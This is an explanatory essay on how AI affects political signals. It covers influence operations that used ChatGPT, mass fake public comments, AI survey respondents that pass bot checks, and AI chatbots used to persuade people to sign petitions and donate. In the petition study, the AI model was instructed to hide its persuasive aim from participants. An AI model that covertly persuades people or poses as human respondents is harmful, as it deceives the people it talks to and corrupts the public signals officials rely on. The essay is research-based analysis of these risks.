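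The Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America. Its local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and wrote much of its material themselves. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators also claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. At least one event took place and made the news in Poland. A Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

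OpenAI had also found small audiences earlier in the year. In June, it reported on accounts, probably Chinese, that had generated comments blaming data centers for rising electricity prices. It found no evidence that the comments had spread meaningfully. In August, it described an elaborate Russian front with an index that rated countries' "sovereignty". The front seems to have reached relatively few people.

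This record probably understates what a good campaign could do, because OpenAI finds only some of the operations that use its models and may never learn of those that use someone else's. A swarm that passed as ordinary public opinion would be the hardest to catch. But the operators' own reports are unreliable because they exaggerate. NPR notes that the Russians took credit for events they hadn't caused. The comments may have failed because nobody was looking at them. Fake comments reach people only if a platform promotes them or they appear where people are already paying attention.

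### What officials learn from a crowd

Officials already pay attention to public opinion. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann explained why a leader might learn from a protest even if it poses no threat. Citizens know from experience how well a policy is working, but the leader doesn't. Protesting takes effort, so moderates do it only if their experience has been bad enough. Extremists protest whatever their experience. The leader therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes the policy if enough protesters are left.

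Suppose a mayor doesn't know whether residents consider a new water charge a nuisance or a disaster. Two hundred committed opponents will march in either case. If the charge is a nuisance, 100 other people will give up their Saturday to join them, and if it is a disaster, 1,500 will. The mayor can tell which it is by whether 300 or 1,700 people march. Now suppose people can protest by clicking a button, and 4,000 mildly annoyed residents click it in both cases. The mayor sees more protesters but can no longer tell from their number how bad the charge is.

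There is good evidence that politicians respond to crowds. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave altered television reports about a protest and showed them to Belgian politicians. The politicians took the issue more seriously and moved closer to the protesters' position when the crowd in the report was large and united.

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist, argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that the size of a crowd has become less informative about what a movement can do. About 250,000 people came to the 1963 March on Washington after months of work on buses, food, sound equipment and discipline. Politicians could infer that its organizers could also run voter drives and boycotts. A movement that uses social media to fill a square in a week may have none of these abilities, and may struggle to agree on what to do next.

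The leader in Lohmann's model wants to know how unhappy people are, while Tufekci is mostly concerned with their ability to act on it. An easily organized march is weak evidence that a movement can organize, but it is decent evidence that the marchers care, because they have given up a day and perhaps risked arrest. Letters and online comments are much weaker evidence of either, because one person with an AI can now produce thousands of them.

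### Fake letters, comments and survey answers

In a field experiment reported in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices could tell AI-written emails from human-written ones. In 2020, they sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the rest. The legislators didn't know about the experiment or that an AI had written to them. They answered the AI's emails less often than the students', but by less than two percentage points overall, and on three of the six issues the response rates did not detectably differ.

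A reply shows that someone in the office thought the email deserved one, but not that it changed the legislator's view of public opinion, let alone their vote. Still, offices have long given less weight to identical form letters, and AI makes it easy to write a thousand letters that share no sentences. Current models also write far better than GPT-3 did. Politicians can misjudge their voters even without fake letters. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) found that US state politicians in both parties thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they were, possibly in part because conservatives contacted them more.

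US regulators have to invite public comments on proposed rules, and they were receiving millions of fake ones before language models were any good. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission got over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some websites over others. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, many of them using real people's names without permission. A 19-year-old college student used automated software to submit 7.7 million opposing repeal.

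The FCC's chairman already favored repeal, and the industry's planners wanted to give him political cover. An official who isn't fooled by a fake consensus can still cite the comments to justify a decision to everyone else.

AI makes fake public comments harder to identify. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program and submitted them to the federal government. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people who tried to tell them from genuine ones did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the government and withdrew his comments.

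In a more recent case, a Southern California air quality agency narrowly rejected rules in 2025 that would have gradually replaced gas heaters with electric ones. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that more than 20,000 comments against the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. When agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency. Some people may have willingly sent text that an AI wrote for them, so this doesn't show how many of the comments were fake. The gas industry and others had also lobbied against the rules, so the comments may not have decided the vote.

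Officials who distrust their inbox can look at opinion polls, where the pollster is supposed to choose who answers. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that AI can fake those answers too. Westwood built an AI respondent that kept to an assigned age, education and set of views, and passed 99.8% of the checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless people. Each completed survey cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election, 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

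Those numbers are small mostly because the race was close. A candidate who leads by 30 people in a sample of 1,500 falls behind if 31 fake respondents choose the other one, and a lead that small was never reliable. Reversing a clear result takes more. If 600 of 1,500 people support a policy, a faker needs 300 additional supporters to raise support from 40% to 50%:

(600 + 300) / (1,500 + 300) = 0.5

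At five cents each, 300 fake respondents would still cost only $15. Getting them into the sample is harder. It is realistic for online panels that anyone can join, but much less so for pollsters who draw home addresses at random and send invitations by mail. Westwood demonstrated a weakness but did not find that anyone had used it to change a published poll.

### When people stop believing the signs

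People may learn to discount anything that is easy to fake. They might give less weight to emails and comments but still take marches seriously, because marches are hard to fake. Few people now believe a restaurant is good because of one glowing review, and some of Lee and Lee's participants resisted when they suspected the agents were working together. Discounting could also discourage fakers, who gain little from writing to an official who ignores them.

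But discounting affects real letters as well as fake ones. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that many constituents are angry about a bill. If they are, 1,000 emails will arrive with probability 0.8. If they aren't, a paid campaign will still produce 1,000 emails with probability 0.1. When the emails arrive, the chance that the anger is real is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

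If AI makes fake campaigns so cheap that 1,000 emails arrive with probability 0.7 even when few constituents care, the same calculation gives a 0.33 probability that the anger is real. If the legislator acts only when real anger is more likely than not, the emails no longer affect the decision. The fakers gain nothing, and constituents who really are angry can no longer get the legislator to act by emailing, even if each of them writes their own email.

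Someone who wants the legislator to do nothing could cause this on purpose. A company that opposes a popular bill could send thousands of clumsy fake emails *in favor* of it and wait for a journalist to notice. Schroeder and colleagues similarly suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion, and that people may falsely accuse real users of being bots. The fake comments about data centers could have this effect even if few people saw them. OpenAI called the debate over data centers legitimate, but a resident worried about her electricity bill is now easier to dismiss as part of a Chinese campaign.

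Officials who stop trusting messages from strangers will probably listen more to people they already know, to donors, and to groups that can afford to send someone in person. Schroeder and colleagues expect a similar shift online. If users and ranking algorithms rely on follower counts and verified accounts to avoid bots, celebrities and politicians will get more attention and ordinary people less. They also see a possible benefit, since people might return to professional journalism, which has editors who answer for mistakes.

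Citizens can lose in the same way. In the river town, people marched because 3,000 neighbors had said online that they would. Suppose the government fills that group with obvious bots, and residents conclude that only a third of the accounts are real and expect a crowd of 1,000. If they put the chance of success at 0.08 and C at 20, the earlier formula gives 8 − 20 + 5 = −7, and they stay home, even though all 3,000 neighbors meant what they said. People who know each other offline would be harder to discourage because they can ask each other who is going.

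## Sharing content to show group loyalty

In May 2025, less than two weeks after Pope Francis died, Donald Trump posted an AI-generated picture of himself in papal robes, and the White House shared it. Unlike a fake crowd, the picture didn't have to fool anyone, because supporters could share it as an expressive act, to show whose side they were on. Such acts are mostly rewarding in themselves (D in the earlier formula), but they can also change p and C by showing supporters how many others are on their side and how far those others might go.

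### What a false story can do for a group

*The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby, 2020) argues that people in a conflict between groups choose stories for their usefulness to the group, often with little regard for whether they are true. It proposes that false stories can mobilize a group, coordinate its attention, and signal a member's commitment.

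Petersen and colleagues' main example of mobilization comes from Donald Horowitz's *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001), which found that rumors circulate before ethnic massacres, typically that the other group has murdered children or poisoned wells and is about to attack. Petersen and colleagues think people learn from these rumors that it is time to attack and roughly how much violence to expect, even though such rumors might be expected to make people flee. That would explain Horowitz's observation that more gruesome rumors precede worse massacres, although intense hatred could also produce both the rumors and the violence.

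Coordinating attention is a separate problem, because people can share an enemy without acting against it. In the hill town, one resident is angry about the roads and another about a jailed cousin. A rumor that the governor plans to sell the reservoir could bring both to the same square on the same day. A true story can do this too, as in Los Angeles in 1992, when riots followed the acquittal of police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King. But true stories are seldom as juicy as invented ones, as Petersen told Salon in 2021.

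Petersen and colleagues illustrate commitment with the old antisemitic lie that Jews murder children and bake bread with their blood. Hardly anyone would invent this independently, so a person who repeats it has probably spent time among antisemites. Peaceful groups also have strange beliefs that mark their members in much the same way, such as the Christian doctrine that God is both one and three.

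Animals also bluff, but their rivals learn to ignore bluffs that become too common. Petersen and colleagues argue that this check is weaker inside a human group, where the teller and the listener both gain if the story helps them win. They present all of this as theory that still needs testing.

They also suggest that leaders can use blatant falsehoods to show dominance. Petersen's example in the Salon interview was the claim that Trump's 2017 inauguration drew a bigger crowd than Barack Obama's. Everyone could see it was false, so making the claim showed how little Trump cared what his opponents thought. This is close to Wedeen's account of the Assad cult, except that Trump couldn't make his opponents repeat it.

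### Followers who were already willing

Petersen argued in a 2020 review paper that demagogues mostly coordinate people who already want conflict. He applied this argument to the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, saying that the rioters "believed in misinformation because they wanted to storm Congress" (Ars Technica, 2021).

Court records partly support him. Scientific American's *How Networked Incitement Fueled the January 6 Capitol Insurrection* describes an analysis of 469 charging and sentencing documents for 417 defendants. Supporting Trump and stopping what defendants believed was a rigged election came up equally often as reasons for going to the Capitol. Many defendants also said or implied that Trump had invited them, which fits the idea of a leader coordinating willing followers.

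A false belief can appeal to people who want a fight and still be necessary for them to show up. Without the claim of election fraud, January 6 would have been a routine count of electoral votes, and few people would have traveled to Washington for it. We can't tell from the records how much the belief mattered, partly because defendants facing prison had a reason to present themselves as misled patriots.

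Marie and Petersen, in *Political conspiracy theories as tools for mobilization and signaling*, extend the argument to hard-to-disprove stories about elites who secretly exploit the public. Such stories draw allies' attention to a threat, and people who spread them can gain status by showing devotion to their group. Leaders can also benefit from these stories. *Why Democracy Fuels Conspiracy Theories* (2022) points out that Trump, a wealthy businessman, and Jair Bolsonaro, a veteran Brazilian politician, both used them to pose as fellow victims of an unjust system.

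Marie and Petersen add that these stories may work best when people sincerely believe them. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because evidence of sincere belief no longer counts against it.

### Why an absurd claim can be the better signal

Suppose half the people in a town support the governor. If 80% of supporters and 40% of everyone else would repeat the claim that the governor shortened waiting times at the clinic, then hearing someone repeat it raises the chance that they are a supporter from 50% to 67%. Now suppose 20% of supporters, and only 1% of everyone else, would say that the governor stopped a flood by shouting at the river. The chance that someone who says this is a supporter is

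0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95

Most supporters won't say it, but those who do are much easier to identify.

Petersen and colleagues argue that outsiders rarely make such claims because they may not know them, and because making them would damage their standing everywhere else. Game theorists call it *burning bridges* when people deliberately make themselves unwelcome in other groups so that their own group can count on them to stay. The harm to the person is mostly social. *Do conspiracy theories efficiently signal coalition membership?* (Mus, Bor and Petersen, 2022) cites research showing that Reddit users who are active in conspiracy communities get more negative replies and more attention from moderators, and that people who share conspiracy theories expect others to shun them. Sometimes the harm is much greater, as when Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions.

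Absurd stories are harder to spread because people can see that they are false. Petersen said in the Salon interview that if you tell a room full of people that the chair in front of them is a rock, they will correct you. A story about a secret meeting is safer because nobody can check it. We should therefore expect unverifiable stories where a movement is recruiting, and ridiculous ones where members are competing to look loyal.

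Mus and colleagues tested part of this theory in two experiments with 2,342 Americans. Participants saw photographs of eight young men, each with a statement about the environment, and later had to remember who said what. Their mistakes showed how they had grouped the speakers. Someone who mixes up two environmentalists more often than they mix up an environmentalist and a skeptic is sorting people by their views.

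Participants did sort the speakers this way, but conspiratorial reasons didn't clearly strengthen the sorting. Its strength (a correlation, r) was 0.15 when no speakers gave such reasons, 0.10 when all eight did, and 0.21 when only one side did. Either difference from 0.15 could easily be due to chance.

This is weak evidence against the theory. The conspiratorial statements were fairly tame, scoring 5.35 for conspiracy in a pretest, compared with 4.36 for the ordinary ones. Each speaker had also just stated his position outright, so a conspiracy theory could add little about which side he was on. A better test would measure whether group members trust a person more, or are more willing to help them, after hearing them say something outrageous.

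### Do people believe what they tell pollsters?

Surveys can also test whether people say false things to support their side. *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration crowd with Obama's* (Schaffner and Luks, 2017) describes a survey of 1,388 American adults just after Trump's 2017 inauguration. All of them saw photographs of the two crowds. Half had to say which picture came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters got it wrong, compared with 8% of Clinton voters. The other half only had to say which photograph had more people in it. The answer was obvious, but 15% of Trump voters chose the emptier one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted.

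That 15% is hard to explain without *expressive responding*, which means giving an answer you don't believe in order to support your side. The figure may understate how common this is, because only Trump voters who recognized the emptier photograph as his had a reason to deny what they saw, and about 59% of those asked had identified the pictures correctly. If 3% would have given the false answer out of carelessness, roughly a fifth of those with a reason to give it did so. The false answer was most common among the politically engaged, and PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) reports a successful replication.

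Still, most Trump voters answered correctly. HuffPost's *Americans Don't Buy The Claim That Trump's Inauguration Drew Record Crowds* reports that in a separate poll without photographs, 41% of Trump voters said Obama's crowd had been larger.

Another method is to pay people for correct answers. If Republicans and Democrats disagree less about the facts when money is at stake, some of their disagreement may have been for show. *Expressive Survey Responding* (Malka and Adelman, 2022) reviews the main experiments, including those by John Bullock and colleagues (2015). The table shows the gap between the parties' average answers in those experiments, as a percentage of the answer scale.

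| Bullock and colleagues | No payment | Paid for correct answers | Paid for correct answers and for "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (prize draw) | 11.8 | 5.3 | not tested |
| Second experiment | 14.5 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Single question on unemployment under Obama | 36.6 | 23.4 | 14.4 |

The gaps fell by a third to a half or more when people could earn money only by being right. The further drop in the last column needs a different explanation, because people in the second experiment could also earn money by admitting they didn't know. They did so about half the time, and those answers counted as the middle of the scale, which alone would cut a gap of 5.8 to 2.9. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have come from people who didn't know the answer and guessed in their party's favor, which isn't quite lying.

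Malka and Adelman think researchers have made too much of these results. Most of the questions were about things few people fight over, such as spending on government debt. In an experiment by Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna (2015), payment cut partisan bias from 9.9% to 3.8%, and asking people to be accurate cut it to 3.4%. But neither worked when the question mentioned that George W. Bush had been president at the time. Payment can also lead people to give the answer they think the researchers want.

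On the most consequential recent falsehood, the evidence points to sincerity. In a survey by Fahey in 2022, 57% of Republicans agreed that Trump was the legitimate winner of the 2020 election. Graham and Yair (2023) found that people who were confident of this stayed confident over time, unlike believers in most political falsehoods, though others only suspected that it was true. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, used eight waves of interviews during and after that election to ask whether such answers were sincere. They largely were, according to Northwestern University's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*

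So the loyalty explanation fits the inauguration photographs well but the stolen-election claim badly, at least if loyalty means saying what you don't believe. Malka and Adelman doubt some researchers' hope that insincere partisans would vote on the facts they privately accept. In their view, people's allegiances are stable, so someone who has to give up one factual claim will find another that supports the same side, and fact-checking can correct each claim without changing votes.

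### Images that nobody takes for real

Sincerity hardly matters when images are openly artificial. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around those countries' 2024 elections. The interviewees in Taiwan were fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who work against manipulation. Those in India also included people who make political content. Many interviewees had expected large numbers of deepfakes but saw few. The paper sorts AI portrayals of politicians by whether they flatter or attack, and by whether the use of AI is obvious.

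| | Obvious | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as Prime Minister Narendra Modi as a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes", such as a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's permission |
| Attacking | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | Deepfakes, such as a speech altered to add a controversial statement |

The Indian creators were not mainly trying to deceive people. Several feared arrest or defamation suits, and one added a visible watermark after Modi called for a ban on deepfakes. Others didn't want to damage the reputation that brought them work. The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team had deliberately made an image cartoonish, because people who understand the story "do not care whether the image is real."

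Creators have an obvious reason to tell researchers that they don't deceive anyone. Daepp and colleagues also describe the creators' aim as persuasion, since the creators wanted to frame how people saw a candidate. The researchers didn't interview ordinary viewers. Their study is good evidence that propagandists don't need to deceive people, but it doesn't show that people share their content out of loyalty. Shrivastav's remark does suggest an audience that already knew the story and liked it.

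Governments and parties have since posted many such images. In March 2025 the White House posted a cartoon, in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli, of a handcuffed woman weeping as an immigration officer arrested her. That August, the press office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, mocked Trump's style with its own AI images, including one of Newsom on Mount Rushmore. In September the Assam branch of Modi's party posted an AI video showing the state overrun by Muslims, to warn of life under its opponents. The video closely resembles the mobilizing rumors that Horowitz described, although nobody could have mistaken it for news footage. In October, after large "No Kings" protests, Trump posted a video of himself wearing a crown and dropping brown sludge on demonstrators from a fighter jet.

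An account that regularly posts jokes can also pass off a faked photograph as another joke if anyone notices. In January 2026 the White House posted, without a label, a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a protester arrested in Minnesota, that had been altered to make her appear to be sobbing. When journalists asked about it, a White House official answered that "the memes will continue."

*Slopaganda* has become a common label for this material, but it doesn't fit very well. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025), who coined the word in *Slopaganda*, define it as unwanted AI-generated content that someone spreads to manipulate beliefs for political ends. But supporters who share a picture of Trump as pope want it, and it may not change any of their beliefs. Klincewicz and colleagues do describe one use that doesn't require belief. They argue that bureaucrats who authorize harsh measures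 don't need to be persuaded and only need something plausible enough to cite.

To study why people share falsehoods, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2021) asked some participants to judge each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it, which halved their willingness to share false ones. They attributed about 51% of the sharing of false headlines to inattention, 33% to mistaken belief, and only 16% to people who knew that a headline was false. Mathias Osmundsen and colleagues (2021) matched the survey answers of some 2,300 American Twitter users to what they had shared, and found that those who most disliked the other party shared the most fake news.

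Inattention and mistaken belief can't explain why people share the fighter-jet video, so deliberate sharing must account for far more than 16% of cases like it. But the motive needn't be loyalty, since some people share it because they find it funny and others because it appalls them.

### What happens when loyalty posts are easy to make

An AI-generated post that took no effort can still show loyalty, because much of a loyalty signal's value comes from the social risk of being seen posting it. A teacher who shares the sludge video under her own name may lose friends and annoy her head of school, whether the video took a month to make or a minute. The risk comes from opponents' outrage. For example, New York's Catholic bishops publicly objected to the papal picture, so Catholics who defended it were choosing Trump over their own clergy.

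AI does weaken the part of the signal that depends on inside knowledge. An outsider once had to spend months in a group to learn its jokes, villains and slang, but can now ask a chatbot for a post that uses all of them. If this raised the share of non-supporters who would repeat the story about the governor and the river from 1% to 10%, the chance that someone who repeats it is a supporter would fall from 95% to 67%, no higher than for the claim about clinic waiting times.

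Anonymous accounts don't risk losing friends over what they share. An operator can make a thousand of them as extreme as the group's most devoted members, and real members who want to keep up may have to go further. Groups that notice the problem could stop treating posts as evidence of loyalty and ask for things a chatbot can't supply, such as money or attendance in person. That would make loyalty harder to fake, but the group would also end up with members who have already done something for it.

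AI can also supply each group with new material every day. Once everyone knows a slogan, it no longer distinguishes insiders, so new jokes and insults help people show that they are keeping up. Daepp and colleagues found Indian campaigners using AI to tailor videos to viewers' caste and occupation. With this kind of tailoring, a party that once had to use the same poster for everybody can give a small group its own images.

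An increase in hateful or ideological posts does not necessarily mean that more people are willing to act. *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* compared 26 people who went on to take right-wing extremist action with 48 who held similar views and didn't, using 119,473 of their social media posts. Hateful or ideological posts did not distinguish the two groups, but talk of violent action, planning and logistics did. Everyone in the study was already an extremist, so hateful posts may still help to tell extremists from other people, but messages about practical arrangements seem more useful for judging which extremists will act.

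## Moving people who already agree to act

Most people who support a cause do very little for it. They may want a fairer voting system or a better life for farmed pigs but have never signed a petition about it, given money or gone to a meeting. An organizer who gets even a few of them to act gains influence without changing anyone's mind. The best evidence on whether AI can do this comes from petition experiments that Tappin and colleagues ran in September 2025 and March 2026.

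### The petition experiments

The two studies recruited 14,779 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions. The causes included proportional representation, facial recognition, child poverty and the welfare of mother pigs. The sponsors were established organizations such as Save the Children and the Woodland Trust. Participants rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale, then chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. About a fifth discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling or fluoride. The model tried to get the rest to sign and was instructed not to reveal this aim.

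Afterwards, participants rated the petition again and could sign it. To sign, they had to open a separate page, enter their full name and email address, and agree to receive the organization's emails. The researchers counted only people who finished every step as signers. The AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

The AI also had some effect on how much money went to the petition's sponsor. In the first study, people who had discussed the petition gave the sponsor about 8p more of their bonus. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with the sponsor when they could switch it to another charity. They clicked slightly more in a dull task that earned money for the sponsor, but that result was no longer clear once the researchers left out the child poverty petition.

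The increase from 12.8 to 19.7 points doesn't show that AI got better at getting people to sign, because the second study also used different instructions and some different petitions. The control group hadn't discussed the petition at all, so part of the effect may come from spending seven minutes on a cause just before being asked to sign. A leaflet or a human volunteer might have produced some of the same effect. Tappin and colleagues found effects of similar size or larger in earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers, though those studies varied a lot.

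### Eight ways to ask

The second study compared eight sets of instructions for the AI, with about 1,000 people in each group.

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how to sign | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to an intention, then a pledge | 20.6 |
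| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labeling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine having failed to act | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about impact | Show what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Give facts and expert findings about the cause | 16.2 |

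All eight worked, and the differences were fairly small. The combined strategy's lead of 2.5 points over the next best could be chance.

In the second study, information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. Some other strategies had no clear effect on attitudes, but people still signed. Similarly, in the first study, information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions, but both raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points, respectively).

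### How much can 15 conditions show?

Tappin and colleagues also tested whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most got the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first study, made from five models and three types of instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18, and neither correlation differs clearly from zero.

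That is weaker evidence than it may sound, because each version counts as only one data point. For a correlation r across n data points, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

This gives −0.47 to 0.55 for the first study and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Treating both as estimates of the same correlation narrows the range to about −0.37 to 0.51, so a very strong relationship is unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible. The true uncertainty is greater than these ranges show, because the 15 versions shared models and instructions and so weren't fully independent. With only about 430 people per version, random error in each estimate would also tend to hide a real correlation.

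The researchers also asked people how much they had learned from the conversation. Versions that people said taught them more also changed their attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies. The correlations between learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. So the studies had enough data points to detect a strong relationship, but they found no strong one between learning and signing.

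These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so someone who comes to like a petition more may still be more likely to sign it. But the correlations suggest that a company or regulator that ranks persuasive systems by their effect on attitudes could get the ranking for behavior badly wrong.

### Supporters and non-supporters

The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, and changed behavior mainly among those who had. Tappin and colleagues counted people as prior supporters if they had rated their support above 5 out of 7. A skeptic might go from 2 to 4 and still not sign, while a supporter might stay at 6 but sign. An attitude survey would detect the skeptic's change but not the supporter's, and counting signatures would do the reverse.

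We would expect this result if persuasion and mobilization are different processes. It also helps with a problem in DeepMind's experiments, which couldn't separate extra supporters from existing supporters who had become more willing to act. But part of the result could have a simpler explanation. Someone at 6 may need only a small push to sign, while someone at 2 could become much friendlier to the cause and still refuse. The AI could therefore affect everyone in the same way and still get most of its extra signatures from supporters.

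The simpler explanation fits the attitude results less well. If supporters had also warmed to the petition, their survey answers should have shown it, and a check suggested that the pattern didn't arise just because supporters were already near the top of the scale. The simpler explanation also doesn't account for why facts about the issue worked well on attitudes but poorly on signing. Mobilization is the better explanation overall, but the separate analysis of supporters and non-supporters was exploratory, so another study should test that explanation directly.

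### Raising money

For their donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Another group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

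Compared with that group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI's lead of 14.7p is much more certain. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which compared donation appeals with different levels of personalization, also found that large language models outperformed humans.

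The canvassers normally meet people in person, but here they had to type and couldn't paste in prepared text. The experiment shows that AI beats canvassers in a text chat, which is also where a campaign would be most likely to replace them with AI.

The AI did well by giving information, although information had been the worst strategy for getting signatures. The instructions called for facts about impact, which show donors what their own pound will do, rather than facts about child poverty, which show how bad the problem is. In the earlier formula, facts about impact mainly raise p, the chance that one's own action makes a difference, while facts about poverty mainly raise B. Someone who already cares about poor children may need only the facts about impact.

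The donation experiment can't confirm that explanation. The AI used only one strategy, so nobody knows whether another would have raised more, and giving information about impact had been an unremarkable strategy in the petition study. Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about. The largest gap was on helping them plan how to act, which the AI hadn't been instructed to do. Those ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

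The two papers are compatible, because AI can do better than people at changing both attitudes and behavior even if the best method for each is different.

### From paid surveys to elections

Everyone in these experiments was paid to talk to the AI, which asked them for a few minutes of their time or less than a pound. Suppose signing a petition is worth −0.5 to someone, in the arbitrary units used for the two towns. A push worth 1 unit would get them to sign. The hill-town resident who expected a crowd of fifty was at −24, so they would still stay at home after the same push.

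Voting is somewhere in between, and campaigns have started to use AI to encourage it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of candidates in the 2026 US midterms use chatbots to text with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia, used one even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI."

Few recipients of AI political texts have much of a conversation. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that one vendor had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. The rate was similar in that year's Wisconsin Supreme Court race, where a group supporting Chris Taylor messaged more than a million voters and got more than 10,000 conversations, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Taylor won easily,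 but that doesn't show whether the chatbot helped. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the chatbot also targeted voters the group had identified as undecided, so it was meant at least partly to persuade.

Now assume, very generously, that each conversation raised turnout as much as the AI raised petition signing in the second study. Per person texted, the effect would be

0.01 × 19.7 ≈ 0.2 percentage points

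Ordinary campaign texts do about as well without any conversation. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* reports that they raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in a field experiment during the 2018 midterms. Vote Forward's *2025 Results* reports a slightly larger effect, 0.3 to 0.5 points, for letters it organized from volunteers to Pennsylvania voters in 2025. Vote Forward thinks such methods get weaker as more campaigns adopt them. If so, AI could make texts less effective by making it cheap for every campaign to send more.

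The difficulty of getting people to talk to a chatbot also limits persuasion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with traditional campaign methods, accounting for both whether voters would receive the message and whether they would accept it. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, summarizes their estimates as $48 to $75 per voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods, though traditional methods can currently reach more people.

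Supporters should be easier to reach than strangers, because many have already signed up for something. A field experiment with Resistbot, an older chatbot that passes its users' messages on to elected officials, gives some support for this. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, found that reminding users to vote, and telling them where and when, raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. That is about seven times the effect of the ordinary texts in 2018, though the elections and the messages were different. The reminders were simple and needed none of the persuasive ability of current models. Resistbot supplied the data and paid Mann a small fee, but had no right to review the paper.

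The evidence on voting is much thinner for those models. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that an AI voter guide increased people's stated *intention* to vote in an experiment with 2,474 Californians and Texans. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested another election chatbot and found no clear effect on whether people said they had voted. No field experiment yet appears to have used official records to measure turnout, or counted protest attendance, after persuasive conversations with a current model.

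### Cyborg propaganda

People respond better to friends than to campaigns. In 2018, people used the app Outvote to text friends urging them to vote, and *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Voter Turnout* estimated that the texts raised the friends' turnout by 8.3 percentage points. The confidence interval starts at 1.2, so the true effect may be much smaller. Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* suggested that some candidates in the 2026 midterms might use AI for organizing in which supporters recruit people they know.

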